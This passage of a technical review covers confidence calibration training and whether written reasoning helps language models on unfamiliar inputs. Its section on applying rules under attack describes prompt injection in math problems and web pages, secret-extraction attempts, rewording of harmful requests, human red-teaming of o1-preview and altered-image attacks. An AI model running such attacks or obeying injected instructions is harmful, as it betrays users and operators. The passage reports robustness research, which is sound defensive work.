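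Sampling also makes learning indirect. If a model writes 0.9 and is wrong, it receives a penalty of 0.81, but that penalty doesn't show that 0.8 would have received a smaller one. The model has to write 0.8 on another attempt before training can compare the two. A small change in the parameters alters the probability of writing "0.9" but not the value of 0.9, so training cannot backpropagate the squared error through the number.

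Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence ($H$) and one for low ($L$). At the point where the model would otherwise write a number, the confidence is the relative probability of the two:

$$c=\frac{p(H)}{p(H)+p(L)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}},$$

where $z_H$ and $z_L$ are their logits. This value changes smoothly with the parameters. The derivative of the squared error with respect to $c$ is $2(c-t)$ for a target $t$, so every response shows training which way to move the confidence and how strongly. The target is a mix of the response's correctness and the success rate on the question, as in CalibSFT. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence, which improved accuracy.

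Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or programming and tested it on both. When the models trained on programming answered mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.117 with CREDO, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.335 after training for correctness alone. CREDO also did best when models trained on mathematics answered programming problems. Its confidence scores are also much finer, giving 372 usable thresholds for selective prediction on mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR.

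The direct gradient seems to be responsible for much of this. In a single training run on mathematics, keeping the two tokens but training them only through the reward raised the ECE from 0.094 to 0.262. However, a simpler design, which trains the model only for correctness and adds a small classifier to predict whether each answer is right, came close to CREDO. It had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, against 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO. The gap was wider on programming, where its ECE was 0.125 and CREDO's was 0.052. These comparisons involved no distribution shift, so they don't show which design would do better on a new subject.

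Another drawback of CREDO is that, unlike stated confidence, its number does not appear in the model's text, so people who use a model through a provider's service can see it only if the provider passes it on.

### Learning to predict disagreement

Correctness is a crude target because each response is either right or wrong. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced it with a measure of how much the model's sampled answers differ. For each training question, the original model generates several answers. With $\lambda_i$ as the eigenvalues of the normalized matrix of similarities between the answers' embeddings, the von Neumann entropy is

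$$H=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i.$$

It is 0 if all the answers are identical and $\log N$ if $N$ answers have nothing in common. Platt scaling, fitted on questions with known answers, turns the entropy into a probability of error $u^*$. The model then reads a question together with an answer it gave earlier, reasons about its uncertainty and states a probability of error $u$. Its reward is

$$R=1-\max(0.05,\,|u-u^*|).$$

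The model learns to predict in one attempt what repeated sampling would have shown. Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and search-engine questions, then tested it on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

| Training | Trivia, ECE | Trivia, AUROC | Arithmetic, ECE | Arithmetic, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the model reasons about its uncertainty | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
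| Squared-error reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The two rewards produced almost the same confidence ranking on arithmetic but very different scales. The squared-error reward left the model worse calibrated on arithmetic than it had been without training, while the entropy-based reward left almost no calibration error. That error was less than half the error on the trivia questions the method was built for, and the method gives no reason why a scale fitted to trivia should suit arithmetic better. The result could be partly luck, since it comes from one model and one new dataset. Like self-consistency, the entropy target misses mistakes that every sample repeats.

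### The cues have to keep their meaning

A model can't observe whether its answer is right. Training teaches it to connect confidence with things it can observe, such as a fraction where the question demands a whole number. Call these cues $\phi$. A reward for accurate confidence pushes the stated number towards the success rate that went with the same cues in training, and the number stays calibrated on new data if

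$$P_{\text{new}}(Z=1\mid\phi)=P_{\text{train}}(Z=1\mid\phi).$$

This is the covariate shift assumption again, with cues in place of questions and the model's own success in place of the correct answer.

Training on HotpotQA shows how the assumption can fail. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, which made missing information a good sign of error. CommonsenseQA provides no paragraphs, but its questions are easy, so a model that treated missing paragraphs as a warning would be underconfident, as RLCR was. SimpleQA also provides no paragraphs, but the same moderate doubt would leave the model far too confident there. This would explain both errors, but nobody has tested which cues the model used.

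The RLCR model's low confidence was often reasonable. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, it gave a wrong name with 25% confidence and noted that the person was not well known in the field. The RLVR model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

Damani and colleagues expect more varied training data to improve calibration on new tasks. Such data could teach a model which cues mean the same thing across subjects, but some errors leave no cue. For example, if a tax threshold changes after training, the model recalls the old figure as easily as before. Because that figure was right during training, a reward for honest confidence would have taught the model to state high confidence in it.

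## The case that written reasoning adapts a model to unfamiliar inputs

The methods described so far mostly take a model's answers as given and try to estimate confidence in them more accurately. Some researchers place more hope in the reasoning trace. A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, but each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The model can therefore reach an answer to an unfamiliar question that it would not have given immediately.

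Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, illustrate this with the question of whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger. Earlier systems such as GPT-4 could get it wrong when they answered directly. A model that first writes 8.9 as 8.90 can compare the two numbers digit by digit. In symbols, the probability of an answer $a$ after reasoning is

$$p_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_r p_\theta(r\mid x)\,p_\theta(a\mid x,r),$$

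where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. These are the same for every input, while the trace $r$ can be different each time. Test-time training, by contrast, changes $\theta$ as well.

### More computation, but no new evidence

When a model writes a trace, it uses only the prompt, its parameters and random numbers. The correct answer $y$ can't influence the trace in any other way, so

$$P(y\mid x,\theta,r)=P(y\mid x,\theta).$$

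Someone with unlimited computing power who had the prompt and the parameters would learn nothing about the correct answer from the trace. But a language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work per token. The prompt "4,817 × 3,962" determines the product, yet a model may not be able to find it in one pass. Writing out the partial products spreads the work over many passes.

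If a parliament raised a tax threshold after the model was trained, reasoning can't recover the new figure. The model would have to get it from a tool or a retrieved document. But the model could still recall while reasoning that tax thresholds change often, which would be a good reason for lower confidence.

A trace is also evidence about whether the model's answer is right, because the answer depends on the trace. In a multiplication problem, a mistake in the third partial product lowers the probability that the model's answer is right, $P(Z=1\mid x,r,a)$, even though it doesn't change the correct product.

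Traces in the training data, by contrast, contain extra information. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 99% of the training questions. With answers alone, it takes about 459 examples to have a 99% chance of exposing the shortcut. If the shortcut's steps differ from the correct ones on half of the questions, seven examples with traces are enough for the same chance.

Altabaa and colleagues extend this idea to distribution shift. Consider every procedure that gives wrong answers to more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test questions. For each one, take the probability that it matches both the correct trace and the correct answer on a random training question. The information $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ is the negative logarithm of the highest such probability, so it describes the wrong procedure that is hardest to expose. With a finite set $\mathcal H$ of candidate procedures,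 a learner that picks one consistent with all its examples will have a test error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

$$m=\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+\log(1/\delta)}{\mathcal I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples. One of their examples is a finite-state machine, which reads a string one symbol at a time and uses a fixed table to move between states. A trace that lists the states reveals the entries of the table. If the training strings are long enough to reach every state, the number of examples needed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the test strings.

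This result assumes that the traces are correct and that the correct procedure is among the candidates. If the training strings never use a table entry that the test strings need, $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ can be zero, and no number of examples is enough.

### Building a new task from known steps

The main explanation of how a trace could help with a new task is composition. A task the model has never seen as a whole may break down into steps it has seen separately. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German through French.

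This example comes from Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, who prove a limit on the error of such chains. ("Chain of thought" is an older name for a written trace.) In their setup, one model carries out all $T$ steps. At each step, it reads the current state, which is the text it is working from, and adds $k$ tokens. Its loss is the average negative log probability of the correct tokens, capped at $B$ per token. Let $R_i$ be the expected loss on step $i$ when the state before it is correct. The expected loss on the final answer then satisfies

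$$R_{\text{task}}\le\frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i.$$

The factor in front of the sum doesn't depend on the number of steps, although the sum itself usually grows with the number of steps. The right-hand side involves only single steps, so examples of those steps are enough to estimate it, without examples of the complete task.

The proof is based on the model's first mistake. Until then, the model's text is identical to the correct text, so a first mistake at step $i$ is made from a correct state, which is the kind of mistake $R_i$ measures. The chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the chances of such a mistake at each step. The factor converts mistakes into losses: if the model's most probable token is wrong, the correct token had a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\log 2$.

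The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The error rates add up to 50%, so the final answer is right at least half of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, the final answer is right $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Steps | Right overall, independent errors | Guaranteed minimum |
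|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 0% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 50 | 61% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 95% | 95% |

The original theorem is looser than this, because $Bk/\log 2$ is always at least 2.

The theorem assumes that the model always picks the most probable token, whereas reasoning models usually sample. It also assumes that each state contains everything the next step needs and that the steps come from the same distribution as in training. Liang and colleagues also exclude reinforcement learning and methods that search among several traces, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to most reasoning models. Such models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, which the setup doesn't account for.

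Without corrections, errors can add up. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which a single mistake makes every later output wrong. If the steps' error rates sum to at most 1, the final loss in this task is at least half the sum of the step losses. So no proof that uses only the step losses can rule out this growth in general.

Using the same model for every step makes learning easier. With $n$ training examples per step and $T$ steps, the part of the bound that comes from limited data grows as $\sqrt{T/n}$, so it doubles when a task goes from 10 steps to 40. It would quadruple if each step were analyzed separately. If the total number of examples is fixed instead, a longer task leaves fewer examples for each step, and this part of the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is still slower than with separate analysis.

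If the steps themselves are unfamiliar, each one adds a term to the sum in the bound:

$$\mathrm{disc}_i=\sup_{\psi}\bigl|R_{D_i}(\psi)-R_{Q_i}(\psi)\bigr|.$$

Here $Q_i$ is the distribution of step $i$ in training, $D_i$ is its distribution in the new task, and $\psi$ ranges over all the models that training could have produced. The term is the largest difference in loss between the two distributions for any of these models. Like the distances in Barber and colleagues' bound on coverage, it depends on correct answers that are unavailable in deployment.

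A small drop in accuracy at each step matters in a long chain. If accuracy on each of ten steps falls from 95% to 93%, the chance that all ten are correct falls from 60% to 48% when errors are independent. If errors can be related in any way, the guaranteed minimum falls from 50% to 30%.

### Tests on letter puzzles and school mathematics

Liang and colleagues tested composition on Atom-Task, a set of puzzles about strings written in an alphabet of six Greek letters. Each puzzle applies a sequence of operations, such as reversing the string, doubling every letter or swapping letters in fixed pairs. For example, doubling αβγ gives ααββγγ, reversing that gives γγββαα, and then swapping α with β and γ with δ gives δδααββ.

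They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one-step puzzles, three-step puzzles, or a mixture of three-step and five-step puzzles. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total. One version learned to write out every step, and another learned to give only the final string. The table shows accuracy on 500 new puzzles of each length, averaged over three training runs.

| Training puzzles | Output | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
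|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Written steps | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 step | Answer only | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | Answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Answer only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

Written steps greatly improved results on puzzles longer than any in training. They also helped with new combinations in a test where one operation appeared in single-step training puzzles but never in longer ones. When that operation was reversal, the model with written steps solved 87.1% of the nine-step puzzles, and the model that gave only answers solved 5.5%. When it was doubling, the figures were 66.7% and 3.4%.

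But accuracy in the table falls faster than it would if every step were equally familiar. If the model trained on single steps made independent errors at a constant rate, its 91.8% on three steps would imply 77% on nine, but it reached only 22%. For the model trained on three-step puzzles, the same calculation gives 98%, compared with an actual 79%. Individual steps probably become less familiar in longer puzzles, because the list of remaining operations is longer and repeated doubling produces longer strings. The extra term in the bound describes this situation.

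Liang and colleagues also removed the list of remaining operations and the input string from each written step. Average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step puzzles, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step ones. The results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the longer puzzles, but they still support the view that each written step must contain the information needed for the next.

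The evidence from ordinary mathematics is less direct. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of worked problems, and tested them on GSM8K. Llama2-7B solved 39.1% with written steps and 8.2% without. Qwen2.5-3B solved 79.2% with written steps and 19.4% without, but it had already solved 64.4% before fine-tuning. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or answer size changed accuracy by less than three points. However, the two datasets are closely related, so this was a mild shift.

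### When a long problem contains a shorter one

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why training on written steps might help with problems of a new length. One of its tasks is to count the paths through a row of positions, some of them blocked, using jumps of one, two or three positions. A trace for a row of 40 records the count at each position, so it includes a full solution for the first 30 positions, which is missing when a model is trained only on final answers.

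Their theorem concerns test problems whose length $n_3$ lies between two training lengths. Let $P_{\text{cover}}$ be the chance that the steps of a test problem appear at the start of some longer training trace. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, then satisfies

$$D_{\text{steps}}\le(1-P_{\text{cover}})\,D_{\text{answers}},\qquad P_{\text{cover}}=\frac{m_2}{m_3\,k^{n_3}},$$

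where each divergence compares the test data with the training data, $m_2$ is the number of longer training problems, $m_3$ is the number of test problems and $k$ is the number of possible values for each input.

The experiments show a large benefit from written steps. Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch to count paths and to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. They also fine-tuned a larger model, Phi-3.5-mini, to recover equations from examples and solve them for new values. For path counting, they trained on lengths 20 and 40 and tested on length 30.

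| Task | Answers only, familiar problems | Answers only, new problems | Written steps, familiar problems | Written steps, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, first version | 39% | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Equations, second version | 49% | 13% | 95% | 91% |

In the first two tasks, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models that wrote out their steps, because they also had to get intermediate results right. Even with 10 million training problems, the models that learned only from answers reached only about 30% on new lengths.

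Exact coverage can't explain these results. A row of 30 positions, each open or blocked, has about a billion possible forms. Even with a single test problem, 30,000 training problems would give a $P_{\text{cover}}$ of about 0.003%, so the theorem would guarantee almost no reduction in the divergence. More plausibly, the models learned the rule for a single step and applied it repeatedly, as in Liang and colleagues' theorem.

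Wang and colleagues also found that repeating the relevant conditions at each step helps, which fits the Atom-Task result about complete states. On new problems in the first version of the equation task, accuracy was 94.7% with repetition and 12.6% without. But without repetition, accuracy was only 43.6% even on familiar problems, so repetition helped the model learn the task as well as handle the shift.

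### Finding the right steps

An Atom-Task puzzle specifies the operations and their order, but most questions don't, so a model that can carry out every step of a new task may still choose the wrong steps.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, study this problem for prompts that contain worked examples. They use the term "compositional shift" for tasks that combine familiar steps in a way that never occurred in pretraining. In their analysis, a model has to infer from the examples which chain of steps the user wants. The part of their error bound that reflects ambiguity about the chain shrinks exponentially with $mK$, provided each step in the examples is clear enough. Here $m$ is the number of worked examples and $K$ reflects how many steps distinguish any two candidate chains. This would explain why examples with written steps help more than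 examples with answers alone.

Another part of the bound is $\mathcal M\Delta$, with

$$\Delta=\sum_c\bigl|\tilde q(c)-q(c)\bigr|.$$

The sum covers every chain $c$ that could have produced the prompt. Each chain has probability $q(c)$ in pretraining and $\tilde q(c)$ among the new tasks, and $\mathcal M$ is at least the reciprocal of the prompt's probability among those tasks.

For a combination that is truly new, $q(c)$ is zero. Bayes' rule then implies that $\mathcal M\Delta$ is at least the probability of the correct chain given the prompt. If the worked examples make the correct chain clear, that probability is close to 1, and the bound allows any error. The theorem therefore offers a plausible account of how examples reduce ambiguity, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will find the right steps for a new kind of task.

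### Applying a stated rule to a new case

Reasoning could also help when a model already has a general rule and must apply it to an unusual case. Attacks on a model test this severely, because attackers look for inputs unlike its training data.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists what a model needs to follow its rules under attack. Suitable rules must exist, and the model must know them, be able to tell instructions from data, and be able to apply the rules to cases outside its training distribution. The experiments address only this last ability, which the paper compares to the work of a judge applying a law that others have written.

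They varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as the correct result plus one. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, while others used a second model to revise the text after each failure.

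For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hostile instructions. In some cases, the success rate rose at first, apparently because a model that hardly reasoned couldn't work out the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

Longer reasoning was less useful where the rules were ambiguous. It helped against a fixed set of known attacks on the models' rules about harmful content, but made little difference when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent, which often left a question with legitimate uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the models' policies, rather than to a lack of robustness. If a rule doesn't make clear whether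 a request is acceptable, more time to apply it may not help.

Human attackers also found it harder to make o1-preview break its rules when the model reasoned for longer. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

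*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of these tests on 12 open reasoning models, varying the length of the trace from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue. With longer traces, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of hostile instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60%. In both tests, the prompt stated the rule the model had to follow. Robustness against harmful requests barely changed.

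These figures count only the final output. When Wu and colleagues also treated forbidden content in the trace as a failure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness against hostile instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. If each token carries a risk of at least $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $L$ tokens is

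$$P(\text{failure})\ge1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p=0.0001$, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A constant minimum risk is a strong assumption, since a model that has decided to refuse may be very unlikely to write anything forbidden afterwards. But the measured decline doesn't depend on that assumption.

The benefit that Zaremba and colleagues found therefore depends partly on hiding the trace from the attacker. How much an exposed trace matters depends on what the attacker wants. An exposed trace leaks any secret it contains, but a hostile instruction in it may do no harm if the model goes on to reject it. Hiding the trace doesn't remove every risk, because a model may call tools while it reasons, and attackers may find ways to extract the trace.

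### Better answers with the same false confidence

These experiments show that written reasoning can make a model right more often on some new inputs, but none of them measured confidence, so they don't show whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy on a new task from 5% to 60%, but the model states 95% confidence in every answer, with or without reasoning. Its ECE falls from 0.90 to 0.35 because more of its answers are right, but its AUROC stays at 0.5, as with any constant confidence.

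Composing several steps could cause such overconfidence. In the ten-step example, each step is right 95% of the time if the state before it is correct, so an estimate based on the last step alone would be about 95%. The final answer is right only 60% of the time. An earlier mistake doesn't necessarily make the last step look harder, since reversing the wrong string of letters is as easy as reversing the right one.

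A better estimate would combine the chances of error at all ten steps, but those chances can change under distribution shift. If accuracy per step has fallen to 93% and the calculation still uses 95%, it gives a 60% chance that all ten steps are correct when the true chance is 48%.

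## The case that reasoning helps only where training has prepared the model

In the last example, a distribution shift lowered the accuracy of each reasoning step from 95% to 93%. Sceptics expect much larger drops, because training fitted both $p_\theta(r\mid x)$, the probability of the trace, and $p_\theta(a\mid x,r)$, the probability of the answer given the trace, on the same data. If the question $x$ is unlike anything in those data, the model has no better basis for writing the trace than for guessing the answer, and a longer trace only adds more unreliable steps.

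Readers may not notice when a model's reasoning fails, because the grammar and layout of a worked solution hardly change from one problem to the next, and the model can still produce them when the logic is wrong. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, warn that such "fluent nonsense" can do more damage than a plainly wrong answer because it looks dependable. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports growing scepticism about whether reasoning traces reflect a model's inner workings, and quotes the researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls the traces "mumblings".

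### Letter puzzles with a missing combination

Zhao and colleagues trained their models from scratch on strings of letters so that they would know exactly what the training data contained. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For the string APPL and the labels F1 F2, the correct trace is NCCY and the correct answer is CCYN.

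They measure the discrepancy $\Delta$ between training and test data by total variation distance, which also limited the loss of coverage in conformal prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their bound says,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test data, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples and $B$ is the largest possible loss. (The proof treats the model as fixed before anyone drew the training examples, which is not true of a trained model.)

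If the test combination never occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound allows a loss of at least $2B$, twice the maximum. The bound is therefore consistent with both failure and perfect performance under shift, so the case depends on the experiments.

| What is new | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Trace and answer both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| The combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
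| The order | F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% |
| One operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Every operation | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

On F2 F2, the model wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model copied the most similar path from training. In another test, a model trained only on F1 F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP, which should give HUSP again. It wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and answered HFCU.

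When only the order of F1 and F2 was new, the model reached the right answer every time through a wrong trace. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so the model could follow the old order and still answer correctly. When string reversal replaced F1, the order changed the result, and the share of right answers fell to zero as well.

Even the 0.01% in the table is probably coincidence. F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA, so applying the wrong one to that string still gives the right answer. The two functions agree on only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

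These failures are striking, but the training puzzles left the rule ambiguous. In the set F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1, every puzzle that begins with F2 continues with F1. A model could learn to follow the second label, or to apply F1 after F2 regardless of the label. Both rules fit all the training data. In Altabaa and colleagues' terms, the information $\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ is zero, because a wrong procedure matches every example. With two operations and one missing pair, this ambiguity is unavoidable. The experiment therefore shows that the models didn't learn the general rule, but it can't show what they would have learned from data that ruled out the narrow one.

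Results from a small amount of fine-tuning support this reading. When about 15 in every 100,000 examples showed the missing combination, the models quickly learned it. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But a few examples would also be enough if a model could already carry out both operations and only the rule for combining them was unclear.

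Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained only on four-letter strings got 100% of those right and none of the strings with two, three, five or six letters. For the five-letter string IGLLQ, it gave a four-letter answer. The model generalized better to new lengths when the researchers grouped the training texts and cut them into segments, which exposed it to a range of lengths.

They also inserted, deleted or replaced random tokens in the puzzles. At a noise level of 5%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for Llama 3 8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B, two existing models that they had fine-tuned on the puzzles. At 30%, accuracy was about 1% or less for both. Some of these edits change the puzzle's length as well as its format, since deleting one of two operation labels turns a two-step puzzle into a one-step puzzle.

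### From toy models to larger ones

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that the experiments are weak evidence about real reasoning models, partly because the model tested had only about 600,000 parameters. He also argues that applying fixed operations in order is computation rather than reasoning, since a reasoning model considers alternatives and often changes direction with a word such as "wait". He adds that people also reason badly outside their own fields, so failure on unfamiliar problems doesn't show that a model's reasoning is fake.

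The last point affects whether "mirage" is the right word, but not whether someone should rely on an answer. The objection about size is now weaker, because the revised text of Zhao and colleagues' paper, published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026, covers models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, as well as the two larger fine-tuned ones. On the missing combination, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step puzzles, both models solved all the two-step puzzles, but none of the one-step puzzles and at most 0.3% of the three-step ones.

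The point about changing direction still holds, because the correct traces in these puzzles never contain a wrong step or a correction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter puzzles may not capture the richness and ambiguity of natural language.

The Atom-Task experiments by Liang and colleagues gave nearly the opposite result with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It solved at least two thirds of the nine-step puzzles even when one operation had appeared only on its own in training. The difference in size can't explain why it did so much better than Qwen3-14B.

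The training data are a more likely explanation. Five operations in many different orders make a model less likely to learn a rule like "F1 always follows F2". Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned on only 5,000 puzzles, while Zhao and colleagues ran 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting any repeats. That much training on one narrow format may have replaced more flexible behavior learned in pretraining. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so this explanation is still a guess.

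Reinforcement learning could change the picture, since it lets a model discover combinations that no one has demonstrated. The evidence is mixed:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression with a target value. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers and expressions with new structures. They remained weak on expressions with most of the work on the right, such as $9-(8\div(1+3))$.
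- *Select and Improve* (2026) chained algebra problems together so that each result fed into the next. If the earlier fine-tuning included two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved performance on longer ones. Without any chains in the fine-tuning, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on two-part problems also helped with three-part problems.

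These results suggest that models often need some practice at combining steps, and that they can then apply the skill to longer or differently shaped problems. But *Select and Improve* notes that its negative result conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

### When the model can't interpret the input

The missing combination tests a model on familiar parts in a new arrangement. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead studies inputs whose parts are unfamiliar. It starts from an anomaly in Zaremba and colleagues' results. Longer reasoning drove the success rate of many text attacks towards zero, but the success rate of attacks using deliberately altered images fell only from 46% to 39%.

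One explanation is the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation at test time protects a model more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. For example, a rule such as "ignore small disturbances in the image" doesn't help a model that can't recognize what the image shows.

An altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, illustrates the idea. Three image-reading models each described the picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to name the subject from each description alone. The least robust model described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The second described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake" both times. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning but correctly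 chose "American coot" with more.

McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three versions of the open model LLaVA with different amounts of training on altered images. The table gives each model's average score on four image benchmarks under attack, and then the results of two further tests.

| | LLaVA-v1.5 | FARE-LLaVA | Delta2-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered images | None | Light, image encoder only | Extensive |
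| Average score under attack | 1.0 | 20.1 | 61.5 |
| Attacker's loss, no instruction | 2.0 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Attacker's loss, instruction to resist | Attack succeeded | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Gain from reasoning, ordinary images | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Gain from reasoning, altered images | 6.5 points | 9.5 points | 11.0 points |

In the first of these tests, the attacker tried to make the model produce a particular text. The attacker's loss is higher the less likely the model is to produce that text. An instruction to ignore any text in the image helped the most robust model a great deal, made almost no difference to the second, and left the weakest worse off. This is what RICH predicts, but each figure is an average of only two runs. The instruction also had little effect unless the researchers started the model's response with a suitable description of the image.

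To add computation without a reasoning trace, they next repeated an instruction in the prompt. With five repetitions, an attacker making large changes to the image needed about 63 attempts to improve it before defeating the most robust model, up from 25. For the other two models, the number rose from about 7 to 9 and from 6 to 7.

With smaller changes to the images, the number for the middle model rose from 19 to 27. McDonald and colleagues see this as further support, since smaller changes keep the image closer to the training data. However, the relative improvement was 45% with small changes and 37% with large ones, and the standard errors for the small changes were about seven attempts. The comparison between models is more convincing than the one between sizes of change.

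The last two rows of the table concern written reasoning. The models classified 200 images with and without describing them first. On altered images, describing them first gained the weakest model 6.5 points and the middle one 9.5, a difference of only six images. Comparing each model's gain on altered images with its usual gain is more informative. The weakest model lost about half of its usual gain, while the other two lost none.

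Even two much larger models gained less from reasoning on altered images than on ordinary ones when they had no special training. The gain fell from 10.5 to 5.0 points for the model with 72 billion parameters, and from 5.0 to 0.5 points for the one with 90 billion.

The most direct test used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that reads images. McDonald and colleagues further trained only its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, to make it less sensitive to alterations in images. With this encoder, thousands of tokens of reasoning clearly improved the model's accuracy on altered images, whereas the original model gained little. When the picture showed a weevil, the insect's characteristic snout came up 28 times in the modified model's reasoning. It came up four times in the original model's reasoning, which described the snout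 as absent and ended in a wrong answer. Since the language model was the same, the difference must come from what the encoder passed on. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning helps much less with visual perception than with text.

The benefit doesn't rise steadily with initial robustness, though. Some versions of the encoder gave high accuracy on altered images with almost no reasoning, but gained the least from more. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement. The same versions did worse on ordinary images, so preparing a model for unusual inputs can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones.

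### Scoring steps with another model

Some systems use a second language model, called a process reward model, to catch mistakes in the trace. It is trained on labelled reasoning steps to score a partial trace from 0 to 1. A search program generates several possible next steps, scores each one and continues from the most promising. But the process reward model also has a training distribution, and some steps may lie outside it.

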